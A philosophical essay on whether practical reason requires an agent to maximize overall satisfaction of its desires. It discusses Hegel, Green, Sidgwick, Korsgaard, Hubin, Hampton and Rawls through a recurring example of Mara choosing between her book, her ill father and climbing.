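Hegel agrees with Mill that desires do not rank themselves, but he doubts that happiness can rank them. In *Philosophy of Right*, he begins with impulses, meaning the desires that people have by nature. An animal has to follow its impulses unless something outside prevents it, whereas a person can step back from any impulse and decide whether to make it his or her own. Korsgaard and Reath's distinction between ends and desires is a later form of this thought.

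Hegel calls the ability to choose among impulses *Willkür*, translated as "caprice" or "arbitrariness". When people speak of freedom, he says, they usually mean this ability to do as they like, but it is a delusion to take it for the whole of freedom. The chooser did not decide which impulses to have. Mara can choose between the book and the mountains, but she did not choose to be attracted to mountains. Hegel sees a contradiction in this. The choice is hers in form, since she could have chosen otherwise, but she depends for its content on impulses she did not choose.

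The difficulty matters in practice when impulses conflict. An impulse is only a tendency towards its own object, so it does not determine how far the agent should follow it. The desire to climb, for example, does not settle how many weeks of climbing would be enough. According to Hegel, the decision to sacrifice one impulse to another is therefore contingent. An agent may decide by calculating which impulse will bring more satisfaction, but Hegel treats this calculation as just one possible basis for an arbitrary choice. This is a problem for the view that aiming at overall satisfaction would make the agent's choices less arbitrary, because the agent would need a reason to adopt that aim too.

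Hegel is no more hopeful about two other methods. Someone who puts a single impulse first and suppresses the others limits and distorts himself, because he could have been a system of many impulses. Someone who tries to rank all his impulses has no criterion for doing so, and in Hegel's view usually ends up repeating general sayings.

In *Philosophy of Mind* (also translated as *Philosophy of Spirit*), Hegel argues that a person who merely chooses will replace one enjoyment with another without end. On his account, no single enjoyment fully satisfies the person, who has already stepped back from it and could have chosen something else. So the person moves from pursuing separate impulses to pursuing happiness, or satisfaction as a whole. This somewhat resembles the regress argument, but here the series consists of enjoyments that follow each other in time, and each may be worth having for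 itself. Eating lunch every day is also an endless series, and it would be strange to infer that no lunch has satisfied anyone. The argument is more persuasive when applied to people who want something lasting from each new enjoyment and keep failing to find it.

Hegel nevertheless considers the idea of happiness an advance, because it makes people compare their impulses with one another, with their means and consequences, and with overall satisfaction, instead of giving in to whichever is strongest at the moment. He thinks this process makes the impulses less crude and is what makes education valuable. Mara is better off for having asked what a year in the village would do to her father, even if she has no final answer.

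But the whole contains only what the impulses supply. Mara wants to know which of her desires to favour, so she asks which choice would make her happiest. To answer, she has to know how much each desire contributes to her happiness, and she can learn this only from her desires. Hegel says that people consider both quality and quantity when settling how far to limit each impulse, but decide in the end by subjective feeling. Happiness, which was meant to be what Mill calls an umpire between desires, is therefore not independent of them.

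Kant thought nobody could form a definite idea of happiness. Hegel's objection applies even if Mara's idea of it is definite. Suppose she feels sure she would be happiest at the cottage. Her certainty reflects the present strength of her desires and could change when they do. Unless something besides those desires supports her weighting of them, she has reported a preference without justifying it.

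A defender of happiness could reply that pursuing it does not leave an agent with the same desires she started with, because comparing desires changes them. When Mara thinks about the year as a whole, she may find that her wish to climb was mostly a wish to get away from the book, and she may stop wanting to climb. I think this is right, and Hegel's remarks about education suggest that he would agree. But the reply is only about which desires survive reflection, and if all three do, Mara again has no measure for comparing them.

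Hegel's own solution is that a fully free will must aim at freedom itself. Natural impulses then have a place in a rational system of rights and duties, which includes property, the family and the state. He thinks that asking which impulses are good, and how to coordinate them, amounts to asking what our legal, moral and social duties are. He praises Plato for looking for justice in the structure of a state. For Mara, this would turn the desire to look after her father into a duty she has as his daughter. It would help with some conflicts, but less with her choice between the book and the climbing, since she has no obvious duty to do either.

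Hegel thinks that the will needs one end, but that end is freedom, not overall satisfaction. His argument also depends on a demanding idea of freedom, on which a choice is not fully free if its content comes from outside the will. Those who think that an agent can set its ends without a master end have to show that choosing among given desires can be like judging court cases, which a judge can decide for good reasons without having written them.

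### Green on one self with many desires

Green, an Oxford philosopher who lived from 1836 to 1882, tried to find the unity that Hegel missed in happiness in the person who has the desires. His argument, which Green, in *Prolegomena to Ethics*, spreads over several chapters, goes roughly as follows:

1. To desire an object, as a person does, is to be aware of oneself as someone who might enjoy it and who has other desires too.
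2. Because of this awareness, the thought of one's other desires always strengthens or weakens the desire that one is acting on.
3. Desires affect each other in this way through an idea of one's own well-being, which includes the satisfaction of them all.
4. So in satisfying any desire, a person seeks the satisfaction of himself or herself.
5. So a rational agent must seek a satisfaction of itself as a whole.

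Premise 1 relies on a contrast with instinct. A hungry baby looks for food without any idea that food would end its hunger, and Green thinks the same may be true of animals, even those that learn from experience. An adult who desires dinner regards it as one possible enjoyment among others, with a time before it and a time after it. Green's example of acting on such a desire is Esau, who in the Bible sells his birthright for a meal. Hunger is a condition of Esau's motive, but Green holds that the motive itself is Esau's idea of himself as finding his good in satisfying his hunger. If it were not, Esau would not hold himself responsible for the sale.

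Green supports premise 2 by appealing to experience. He says that people are never so absorbed in one desire that the thought of gaining or losing other things makes no difference to them, though the difference may be too small to show in what they do. This seems true of most people most of the time, but "never" is harder to accept, since people who are panicked or infatuated can think of very little else.

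Green gives the example of a man who has set his heart on entering Parliament. His aim involves many desires, perhaps for influence, for the respect of his neighbours and for the success of a cause. Green argues that each desire is stronger because the man expects winning the seat to satisfy the others too, so they are not separate forces that happen to push in the same direction. The man has also come to identify his well-being with winning the seat. People with more divided aims are more open to chance desires, but Green thinks that an idea of happiness affects even these.

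Green points out that if people had no desires for particular things, there would be nothing for their happiness to consist of. The end he describes is therefore inclusive, and he does not claim that people want ordinary things for the sake of happiness.

Green's argument depends on premise 3. Suppose that Mara is about to book a room in the village, remembers her father and puts down the phone. On Green's account, the thought of her father made the village less attractive by way of an idea of her own well-being. But the thought could also have done this directly. She wants him not to be alone, sees that going to the village would leave him alone, and so wants to go less. Premises 1 and 2 are true on both accounts, and nothing in the example favours Green's. Like Mill, he seems to have assumed that two desires can affect each other only by way of a third thing.

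There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. If everyone who acts seeks self-satisfaction, it is unclear how reason could require it, for the same reason that Korsgaard gave against an imperative to pursue happiness. Green answers that people seek self-satisfaction in everything they do but often look for it where they cannot find it, for example in mere pleasure. The saint and the pleasure-seeker both seek self-satisfaction, but through different objects. Reason then requires people to look in the right place. But this answer assumes that there is a right place, and that it is the same for all of a person's desires.

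### Sidgwick's objections

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and contemporary of Green, objected that "self-satisfaction" is ambiguous. It could mean the satisfaction of a desire the self has. In that sense, everyone who gets what they want obtains self-satisfaction, and it is trivial that people seek it. If Mara wants her father to be well and he recovers, her desire is objectively satisfied, but this doesn't show that she was aiming at anything for herself.

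The word could also mean subjective satisfaction, a kind of pleasure. The claim that people always seek this pleasure is not trivial, but it is false, and Green himself denies it. He says that people can take pleasure in success only if they already wanted to succeed, and that they sometimes seek self-satisfaction even when they know they will lose more pleasure than they will ever gain from it.

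Finally, it could mean the satisfaction of the whole self, in all its desires or capacities. Step 5 requires this meaning, but Green's evidence supports at most the trivial one. The argument looks convincing only if the reader confuses the two.

Sidgwick's other objection is that one self can have many desires without those desires having one object. Mara has all three of her desires, but it doesn't follow that she has one overall aim, just as it doesn't follow from her writing all her letters that she writes them to one person. This resembles the mistake that Anscombe and Geach found in the regress argument. Green has shown that all the chains of desire start from the same self, but he still needs to show that they lead to the same end.

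Sidgwick also disputed Green's description of choice. Green thinks that to will something is to identify oneself with one of one's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* quotes an example in which a man feels an impulse to avenge an insult, a bodily want, a call of duty and a fear of the consequences. While he hesitates, these influence him but are not yet his will. He wills when he takes the object of one of them as his good for the time being.

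Sidgwick accepted this for simple cases, in which a single definite desire prompts each alternative. But people often choose actions that they know will have effects they are averse to. If Mara moves to town knowing that the book will suffer, then in a sense she chooses that too, though she certainly does not desire it. She may also be moved partly by a wish to impress her brother, which she dislikes in herself and tries to suppress. She chooses a mixture of things she wants, things she puts up with and motives she would rather not have, and it is hard to describe all of this as the satisfaction of herself.

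### A better argument from responsibility

Green says that anyone who acts for the sake of something good must conceive it as his own good, even if he acts only because he cares about other people and expects to suffer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, much as Sidgwick does, that an idea of what is good may be mine, in that I have it, without being an idea of what is good for me. Green seems to have confused whose idea it is with what the idea is about.

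The encyclopedia also suggests a reply: when people adopt an end and organize their plans and feelings around it, they make it part of their own good, so their lives go better or worse depending on whether the end succeeds. If I decide to become a parent, my children's well-being becomes part of mine. This is convincing for parents, and probably for Mara and her father, but less so for someone who sends money to strangers and never thinks about them again. The reply also faces the earlier difficulty about freely chosen happiness, because Mara can't use her good to choose her ends if choosing them makes them part of it.

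Defenders of Green, such as David Brink and Terence Irwin, have a better reply if they begin with responsibility. On the encyclopedia's account of Green, animals and small children act on their strongest desires, or at most work out how to satisfy them. Responsible agents can distinguish how intense a desire is from how much authority it should have. To do this, they have to stand back from each desire and ask what it would be best for them to do on the whole, as people who will still exist tomorrow and next year. So the self is unified in that one subject not only has all the desires but also has to assess them all by asking this same question.

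This answers part of Sidgwick's objection. An agent who considered each desire only by itself could not be responsible for choosing between them. But an agent can ask one question about all its desires without having one end. A hiring committee can decide which candidate would be best for the job without supposing that the best candidate has the most of some single quality. Mara can ask what she should do this year, all things considered, and conclude that her father needs her, without measuring the three places on any scale.

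Green calls this one end self-realization, which on the encyclopedia's reading is a life of activities that embody rational control of thought and action. This proposal has the advantage of explaining why a rational agent should care about the end, since the capacities a person exercises in such a life are the same ones that make the person subject to reasons. Green concludes that the requirement to realize oneself is categorical, because it doesn't depend on what one happens to want.

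Even if he is right, self-realization is different from overall satisfaction. The infallible adviser from the discussion of Kant could offer to make all of Mara's decisions, and guarantee that more of her desires would be satisfied, and more fully, than if she decided for herself. She should accept if her master end is overall satisfaction, but if it is self-realization she should refuse, because she would no longer be exercising rational control over her life. So the best version of Green's argument supports a different master end from the one claim 2 requires.

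Green also argued that a sum of pleasures is not itself a pleasure, so anyone who thinks people can desire only pleasures cannot consistently tell them to seek the largest sum. As the encyclopedia notes, this argument doesn't affect Sidgwick, who thought pleasure is the only ultimate good but not the only thing people desire. It also doesn't refute the aim of greatest overall satisfaction, since a person who can form an idea of a whole can presumably want the whole. But it shows that Green was not trying to establish an end that an agent could maximize by adding up satisfactions.

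Self-realization does not seem to rank Mara's three places, because she could exercise rational control over her life in any of them. Green admits that his idea of the good is vague compared with pleasure. He adds two points that might help. One is that a person cannot fully realize himself alone, because his interests include the good of other people for their own sake. This makes the good of Mara's father part of her own good, but it does not show how much of the book she should give up for him.

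The other is that a self that persists through time will look for a permanent good, not just a series of passing satisfactions. Green thinks ties to other people help provide this, since a person who identifies with his family can care about a future he will not live to see. But permanence cannot rank Mara's ends if it means how long each good will last. The book might be in libraries for a century. If her father has only a year to live, time with him is the least permanent of the three, and that is a reason to go to him first.

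## Korsgaard's case against maximum satisfaction as a requirement of reason

Green's best argument supports self-realization, not overall satisfaction. But many philosophers and economists think that aiming at the greatest overall satisfaction needs no special argument. In their view, an agent has reason to take the means to its ends, and since it has many ends, it has reason to achieve them as fully as it can. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that they are mistaken. She calls the principle that a rational agent should maximize the satisfaction of its own desires the egoistic principle. Following it need not be selfish, since people also desire the good of others.

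### From means and ends to the maximum

The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the means to its ends, whatever they are. The egoistic principle also requires the agent to have maximum satisfaction as an end and to prefer it to any particular desire that conflicts with it. Korsgaard points out that neither of these additional requirements follows from the instrumental principle.

Suppose Mara's desires for the book, her father's company and climbing have weights of 5, 4 and 6, and she can have the book and her father's company together, but neither with climbing. The maximum compossible set is then the book and her father's company, with a total weight of 9. The egoistic principle requires her to give up climbing, although it is what she wants most. The instrumental principle requires only that if she is going to climb, she get boots.

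Defenders of the egoistic principle reply that maximum satisfaction is just the fullest possible achievement of the ends an agent already has, not an extra end. Korsgaard compares this with Mill's attempt to prove that the general happiness is good. Mill explained in a letter that since A's happiness is a good, and B's and C's are too, their sum must be a good. The argument would work if happiness were like land, because a farmer who buys the next field keeps the fields he had. But the greatest total happiness may require B to be miserable, and then B's happiness is no longer part of it. Similarly, Mara's maximum satisfaction leaves out one of her ends, climbing.

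Korsgaard says that the sacrificed desire, like the sacrificed person, seems to have some right to protest. The two cases differ, though, because B gets nothing from A's happiness, whereas Mara gets the book and her father's company in return for giving up the climbing. So a sacrifice is easier to justify within one life than between lives. But saying that the book and her father's company make up for the climbing already involves comparing them, and the instrumental principle provides no way to do that.

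### What people really want

Korsgaard sets aside the view that satisfaction is the only thing people want for its own sake. If that view were true, everything else would be a means to satisfaction, and the instrumental principle would be enough. She sets it aside partly because of an argument by the eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler that getting something can satisfy a person only if they wanted the thing itself. If Mara didn't care whether her father recovered, his recovery would not satisfy her.

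Korsgaard thinks that most defenders of the principle rely instead, usually without noticing, on the assumption that people really want only what is consistent with their happiness. We can rightly say that someone who mistakes white vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass. But a defender of this view has to say the same of an addict who wants heroin, even though he knows what he is about to take, or of a man who wants an affair that will destroy his marriage. Korsgaard finds this "not only false but hilarious" as psychology.

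The thought that the addict doesn't really want the heroin seems partly right. Korsgaard's explanation is that we think it irrational for him to want it, and we expect deliberation to change a rational person's desires. This may well be true, but then his "real" desires are the ones he would have after deliberating well, so they can't be the starting point for working out what he should do.

Korsgaard also warns about the word "interest". If Mara has an interest in going to the village, this may mean that she is drawn to it or that she has good reason to go. The claim that she should maximize the satisfaction of her interests is substantive in the first sense but empty in the second, where it means only that she should do what she has reason to do. "Preference" can also mislead, because it suggests that Mara has already compared her options.

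### Mistakes and irrationality

Someone who adds vermouth and olives to white vinegar, believing it is vodka, has made a factual mistake, but what she does is perfectly sensible given that belief. If people really wanted only what fits their happiness, every imprudent person would be like her. An addict, for example, would take heroin only because he had miscalculated its effect on his happiness. Korsgaard concludes that the egoistic principle would then describe how people behave without requiring anything of them, because nobody could knowingly violate it.

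Some social scientists might be content with a description, but they would then have to give up telling people what they ought to do, except in the sense of "ought" that expresses a prediction. In that sense, a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't, the prediction was wrong, but he need not have done anything irrational. "You ought to see a dentist" would likewise mean only that you would go if you understood the facts. Korsgaard adds that many regularities in human behaviour have nothing to do with reason. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticized, it would not follow that reason required them to.

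In Korsgaard's own view, which she takes from Kant, principles of reason describe something a person does. Suppose I believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining, the match is off. A blow to the head might cause me to believe that the match is off, but I would not have inferred it. To infer it, I have to put the two beliefs together and draw the conclusion. Korsgaard compares principles of reason with the rules of English grammar, which describe how people construct sentences insofar as they are speaking English. A person can break a rule and still be trying to speak English, so the rules are standards as well as descriptions.

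This lets her say that the addict is irrational and not just mistaken. On the view she rejects, addiction makes him believe that heroin is consistent with his happiness, and he acts on this belief. On her view, addiction weakens his control over what he does, and he then hides this from himself by thinking that just this once won't hurt. People who act on a hypnotist's suggestion similarly make up a plausible reason for what they did. No doubt some addicts misjudge the risk, but if even one person has taken heroin while knowing that it was bad for him overall, then people don't want only what fits their happiness.

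### What gets a person to the dentist

Suppose the egoistic principle is a real requirement that people can either follow or violate. Korsgaard asks what moves those who follow it. She distinguishes an incentive, which makes an action seem worth considering, from the principle by which a person decides whether to act on the incentive. Desires are incentives, but she argues that they cannot be the only ones.

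Korsgaard's example is a person with a bad tooth who is afraid of the drill but also wants to avoid toothache later. The egoistic principle requires this person to go to the dentist. Korsgaard argues that the desire to avoid toothache can't be what moves the person to go, because if it were strong enough, the person wouldn't have been tempted to stay at home. So the person must be moved by the thought that going is better overall. That thought comes from applying the principle, so reason itself supplies the incentive.

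If this is right, the egoistic principle loses one of its main attractions. People often think it is easier to explain than morality, because following it seems to mean doing what we want most. But the person with the bad tooth has to be moved by the thought of what is better overall, just as somebody who has promised to help a neighbour paint his house, and would rather go to the beach, has to be moved by the thought of what the promise requires.

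However, the argument overlooks that a weaker desire can still tempt someone. Mara may be tempted by a second slice of cake and easily refuse it because she would much rather not feel sick. Similarly, a person can be tempted to stay home from the dentist even if the desire to avoid toothache is stronger than the fear of the drill. Korsgaard needs a case in which the fear is stronger and the person goes anyway. There seem to be many such cases, but followers of Hume can describe them differently.

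They can say that thinking about all the consequences gives people a new desire, an all-things-considered preference for going to the dentist, and that this desire moves them. Hume thought that what we call the victory of reason over passion is usually the victory of a calm passion over a violent one. Thinking about next week's toothache might simply make a person want more strongly to avoid it, so this reply doesn't depend on the idea that deliberation uncovers what people really wanted all along.

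Korsgaard could answer that it matters how the new desire arose. If the person wants to go to the dentist because they judge that going is better overall, then a judgement about reasons has produced the desire, which is close to what she meant by reason supplying an incentive. If the desire came just from imagining the toothache vividly, reason need not have moved the person, but the egoistic principle had no part in it either. If the same person had imagined the drill more vividly than the toothache, and so preferred to stay at home, the Humean could not use this account to call staying irrational.

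The Humean reply is therefore a plausible account of motivation, but it doesn't support the claim that reason requires maximum satisfaction. If Mara decides, all things considered, that she would rather be in town because her father is ill, she can act on that preference without having compared amounts of satisfaction.

### Whether the maximum is good

A defender of the egoistic principle could say that maximum satisfaction is what is good for a person, and that reason requires people to pursue their good. Korsgaard asks what makes it good. If it is good because people desire it, then it is only one desired thing among others, as in her objection to Kant.

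Another argument is that satisfying any desire is good, so maximum satisfaction contains the most good, and more good seems obviously better than less. Korsgaard replies that this would settle the matter if satisfaction were the only thing Mara wanted for its own sake, but Mara also wants to climb. An imprudent person can admit that prudence would bring more satisfaction and still ask why that is a reason to give up something else he wants.

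Korsgaard's reply depends on what the imprudent person admits. If he grants that one option is better for him, all things considered, it is odd for him to ask what reason he has to prefer it. But he can sensibly deny that the option with more satisfaction is the better one. He may think climbing is good because of what mountains are like, not because it satisfies a desire. If so, adding up his satisfied desires will not show how much good his life contains.

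The defender could avoid conflict by saying that only the maximum compossible set, and the things in it, are good. Climbing is not in Mara's set, so on this view it gives her no reason to do anything. But this makes the value of climbing depend on odd facts. If a new railway allowed Mara to climb at weekends without neglecting the book or her father, climbing would join the set and become good, although neither climbing nor her desire for it had changed. It would be more natural to say that climbing had always been good and that she could now fit it in.

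The defender also can't explain why the set is good by saying that it is good to satisfy desires, since on this view it is not good to satisfy the desires outside the set. Korsgaard concludes that the position is a dogma. Nobody can refute it, but she thinks this is no cause for celebration, because the same is true of all dogmas. The principle then rests on a rational intuition that maximum satisfaction is the good. Many philosophers believe in rational intuitions, so this doesn't refute the principle. But it should embarrass anyone who prefers the egoistic principle because it seems to need only desires and the means to satisfy them.

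### Desires about oneself

So far, Korsgaard has asked why anyone should accept the egoistic principle. In the rest of the lecture she asks what it means. If the principle tells people to pursue their own good, one might expect it to apply only to what they want for themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested testing whether a desire is of this kind by writing it in the form "I want that ..." and checking whether the description of what is wanted mentions the person who wants it.

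Korsgaard thinks that this test is better at detecting narcissism than self-interest. A remorseful man may want himself to suffer. A scientist may want to be the one who discovers a cure for cancer, even if she will never need the cure. Both desires pass the test, but neither is obviously a desire for the person's own good. Even if the test worked, it would be unclear why reason should favour self-interested desires over others that the person cares about more.

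Economists usually avoid the problem by counting all of an agent's desires, whatever they are about. On this view, the agent is egoistic because it deals with conflicts between desires by seeking as much satisfaction as possible. Korsgaard therefore has to ask what this satisfaction is.

### Pleasure as an aim and as a measure

Rawls's story of the soldier and the devil counts against the view that the satisfaction an agent should maximize is subjective, since a soldier who aimed at the pleasure of good news would let his family suffer to get it. Korsgaard adds that people who pursue pleasant beliefs regardless of the facts can lose touch with reality.

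A more modest proposal is that objective satisfaction is what matters, but subjective satisfaction measures how much. To weigh the book against her father's recovery, Mara would ask how pleased she would be to learn of each. Korsgaard objects that how pleased she is should depend on how important each is to her, not the other way round.

This objection proves less than Korsgaard wants. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on the temperature and doesn't determine it, but people can still use it to measure the temperature. Similarly, Mara's pleasure might be good evidence of what matters to her, even though it doesn't make anything matter. But it is not very reliable evidence. A person may be more pleased when a football team wins than when a distant cousin recovers from an illness, and still think the cousin's recovery more important. To correct for this, Mara would need some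 other idea of how much each thing matters.

### The dilemma about weights

To maximize objective satisfaction, Mara first needs weights for her desires. Korsgaard argues that these weights must come either from reasons or from psychological facts about Mara, and that the egoistic principle faces a problem either way.

Suppose the weights come from reasons. Mara can't weight each desire by how much it contributes to her happiness, because the calculation was supposed to tell her that. But she might use another standard, such as the view that friendship gives her stronger reasons than comfort does. There is nothing wrong with deciding this way, but she is then simply working out what she has most reason to do. For Korsgaard this is just balancing, and nothing about it is distinctively egoistic.

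It also need not be a form of maximizing. Suppose Mara thinks that any improvement in her father's safety, however small, comes before any number of pages of her book. Let each page have weight *w*, and let some improvement in his safety have weight *s*. If she adds up weights, then *n* pages will outweigh the improvement whenever

*n* × *w* > *s*.

If the book can be no longer than 300 pages, she can prevent this for a particular improvement by making *s* more than 300 times *w*. But if improvements can be as small as you like, and their weights shrink with them, some will have less weight than a single page. She could set *w* at zero, but then the pages would not count even when her father was equally safe either way. So her view is clear, but no weighted sum of this kind can represent it.

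If the weights come from psychology, Korsgaard thinks the natural candidate is the intensity of each desire, or how badly Mara wants each thing. This would give her a maximum, but it would be a maximum of satisfaction only if stronger desires were more satisfying to fulfill. Hume believed they are, but smoking may be a counterexample, since a person can crave a cigarette badly and get very little satisfaction from it.

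The theory is also no longer neutral about what people value, although its defenders often claim it is. It gives a commitment only as much weight as the feeling that goes with it. Mara may have no strong feelings about visiting her father on a wet Tuesday and think this has no bearing on whether she should go. Korsgaard concludes that the egoistic principle depends on a picture of happiness from the introspective psychology of the eighteenth-century British empiricists.

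A defender might try to avoid the dilemma by inferring the weights from Mara's choices, as economists often do, so that she does not have to inspect her feelings. But if she has not yet decided how to compare the book with her father's company, there may be no choices from which to infer the weights. If she has decided, she no longer needs the weights to make the comparison.

Korsgaard doesn't claim that the egoistic principle is incoherent, or that people shouldn't care about happiness. She suggests in a note that some version of Aristotle's view of happiness, as the excellent activity of our healthy faculties, is much more plausible than the idea of a maximum of satisfied desires.

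### Why an agent might need balancing

Even if reason doesn't require anyone to maximize satisfaction, it may still require balancing. Korsgaard's argument for this begins with the instrumental principle. If someone gave up an end every time he felt bored or tempted by something else, it would be misleading to say that he had a will to pursue it, because he would do whatever his latest impulse prompted. So she thinks that following the instrumental principle is part of having a will, and not just a rule for using one well.

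Korsgaard suggests that balancing does the same for projects as the instrumental principle does for impulses. Imagine that Mara spends March writing a book and forgets that she has a father. In April she looks after him and forgets about the book, even throwing away her notes to make room for his medicines. She is efficient in both months. But it is hard to say what she has decided to do with her year, since each project takes her over while it lasts. Korsgaard says that such a person would be "a mere heap of projects".

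Korsgaard admits that this is vague and that she is not perfectly happy with it. It is also unclear how much balancing a will needs, since plenty of people neglect their parents when busy and are still agents. She can reply that a will may be more or less unified, just as people can speak English more or less correctly. But then the argument supports only as much balancing as a person needs to remain an agent.

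Korsgaard's argument, like Green's, starts from the unity of the self. But Green concluded that a person must have one end, whereas Korsgaard requires only that one agent take account of all its projects when it makes a choice. She thinks it is not even remotely plausible that people exercise their wills only when they aim at maximum satisfaction.

### A Humean defence of ungrounded ends

Korsgaard (2008) argues in a companion paper, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that Hume's followers cannot explain even the requirement to take the means to one's ends. She thinks there can be no such requirement unless reason also requires some ends. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) replies to this paper and not to the lecture, but his reply bears on both.

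Hubin begins with the king in *The Little Prince*, who orders his subjects to do only what they would do anyway. When the little prince asks for a sunset, the king looks up when the sun will set and promises to command it then. If people's ends were just whatever their behaviour showed them to be pursuing, the instrumental principle would be like the king's commands, and nobody could disobey it. Hubin agrees with Korsgaard about this, but he denies that Humeans have to define ends that way.

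In Hubin's example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother but keeps making remarks that start quarrels. Her behaviour doesn't serve her end, so the principle can require her to change it. Hubin also imagines that she tries to keep the peace because she wrongly thinks this will improve the relationship. He accepts that this mistake about the means need not be a failure of rationality. To answer Korsgaard, he needs a case in which Amelia knows what her remarks will do and makes them anyway. Such cases are easy to find in most families, so his answer succeeds.

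Korsgaard's other objection is that Humeans still have to explain why people ought to pursue what they really want. Hubin answers with an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A law is valid if it has the right relation to the basic rule that officials accept for identifying laws. But the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, just as the metre bar in Paris, when it was the standard for measurements in metres, could not itself be measured correctly or incorrectly. Hubin thinks an agent's ultimate ends are like the basic rule. An action is rationally advisable if it best promotes them, but they are neither rational nor irrational themselves.

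The drawback of this view is that it makes rational advice less important. Hubin accepts that committed Nazis may have reasons, in his sense, to do terrible things, and he would urge them to act against those reasons. This will disappoint anyone who wants reason to fully settle what to do, but that doesn't make the view false.

If Hubin is right, Humeans don't need to show that satisfying desires is good, so they avoid Korsgaard's argument about what makes the maximum good, but not her dilemma about weights. Hubin imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her mother but could achieve none of her other ends if she put in the effort it would take. He describes the relationship as requiring more than she can give up, or more than she is willing to. If she keeps wasting effort on it, he thinks she has reason to try to get rid of the desire. But the relationship requires too much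 only if her other ends together count for more than it does. A metre bar can serve as a standard because it has one length, but Amelia has several ends, and nothing in Hubin's account determines how much of one is worth how much of another.

### Hampton on expected utility

The philosopher Jean Hampton raised a similar problem for expected utility theory, which tells agents to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In *Rational Choice and the Law*, an essay on the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, Hampton (1992) notes that rational choice theorists usually follow Hume in treating reason as purely instrumental. But she reports that Coleman thinks telling people they ought to maximize utility, understood as the satisfaction of their preferences, attributes to them an end that comes from reason.

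This is close to Korsgaard's opening argument, and Hampton calls it controversial. It works only if utility is something to aim at. If utilities just represent an agent's preferences, an agent who maximizes utility is only choosing what it prefers, and has no further end. But a utility function can represent the agent's preferences only if they meet certain conditions, and it isn't clear that these conditions have anything to do with means and ends. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, contrasts two views of expected-utility theory. David Gauthier treated it as a way of working out the idea that reason is only instrumental, whereas Leonard Savage's work suggests that it formally describes reasoning that is not instrumental at all.

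A case similar to one that the economist Peter Diamond discussed in 1967 shows why this is hard to settle. Mara's father has a watch, and he asks her to decide which of her two nephews should have it. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If giving the watch to either boy has a utility of 1, the expected utility of the toss is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.

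According to the theory, she should therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the watch to the older boy. But she wants each boy to have a chance, so her preference for the toss seems reasonable, and she has not failed to take the means to any end.

A defender of expected utility theory can describe the outcomes more finely. "The older boy gets the watch after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "the older boy gets it because Mara picked him", and Mara's preference fits the theory if the first has a higher utility. But if any difference between outcomes can count, the theory can accommodate almost any choice. Someone therefore has to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about, which is a judgement about ends.

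*Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (2009), a chapter from Hampton's book *The Authority of Reason*, considers a more careful defence of expected utility theory. It treats the theory as a "global" account of instrumental reason, which tells agents how to satisfy one preference when they have many. Mara needs such an account. But the chapter cites experiments in which people consistently violate the theory's conditions, and some of these violations seem so reasonable that the theory appears to fail both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should.

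Hampton's argument applies more widely than Korsgaard's, because it doesn't depend on what satisfaction is or on how anyone measures the intensity of desires. Hampton also argues in the book that nobody can understand instrumental reasons without appealing to some objective authority. Hubin would reject this bolder claim, but someone who rejects it can still agree that expected utility theory requires more than taking the means to one's ends.

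*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports the more modest conclusion. Separability, the core requirement of expected utility theory, is roughly that the value of what happens if the coin lands heads should not depend on what would have happened if it had landed tails. Mara violates this because she thinks that giving the older boy the watch on heads is fair only if the younger boy would have had it on tails. The paper argues that the best instrumental case for separability is that agents who violate it do badly by their own standards in some series of choices. Mara, for example, might toss the coin, see that the older boy has won, and then prefer another toss to handing him the watch, and so on forever. But the paper also argues that an agent's attitude to an uncertain prospect may be part of what the agent wants for its own sake, in which case this argument doesn't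 show that the agent is irrational. If Mara wants each boy to have had a fair chance, one toss is enough, and she can give the older boy the watch.

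## How an agent could choose ends without a master end

If Korsgaard is right, reason requires Mara to consider how her ends affect one another, but not to aim at the greatest total satisfaction. She still has to decide where to live. Several philosophers have described ways for her to compare or revise her ends without appealing to total satisfaction. Others think her reasons may not settle the matter, and that she then has to settle it by committing herself.

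### Rawls on plans of life

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection and with full knowledge of the relevant facts. He calls such reflection deliberative rationality. A plan of life is vague about later years, and people fill in the details as they learn what they want and what they can get.

Deliberation starts with three rules that Rawls calls counting principles, because a person can apply them by listing aims, without judging how much each aim matters. The first is to choose the most effective means to an aim. The second is to prefer a plan that achieves everything a rival plan achieves and something else besides. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and more, she should go to Paris. The third is to prefer, when two plans serve roughly the same aims, the plan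 that makes some of them more likely to be achieved and none less likely.

Let A(p) be the set of aims that plan p achieves. By the second rule, p is better than q if A(p) contains everything in A(q) and at least one other aim. Taking only Mara's main aim in each place,

A(cottage) = {book}

A(town) = {father}

A(village) = {climbing}.

None of these sets contains another, so the rule does not help her. Now suppose a climbing centre opens in town and gives her everything she wants from climbing. Then A(town) = {father, climbing}, and she can rule out the village. She still has to choose between the cottage and the town.

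Rawls calls the remaining plans the maximal class, and says that each of them is superior to every plan outside it. This is slightly too strong, since the cottage remains even though it is not better than the village under the rules. A plan remains as long as no other plan beats it.

Counting aims can also mislead. Rawls assumes that a person's happiness depends partly on the proportion of their aims that they achieve, and he uses this to argue for plans with more aims. If Mara has *n* aims and achieves *k* of them, adding another aim and achieving it raises the proportion from *k*/*n* to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), provided that *k* is less than *n*. So if she achieves two aims out of three, she can get from 2/3 to 3/4 by deciding to whistle every morning and doing it. Rawls could reply that happiness depends only partly on this proportion. But to explain why whistling adds so little, Mara has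 to judge that some aims matter more than others, and she cannot work out which from the counting principles.

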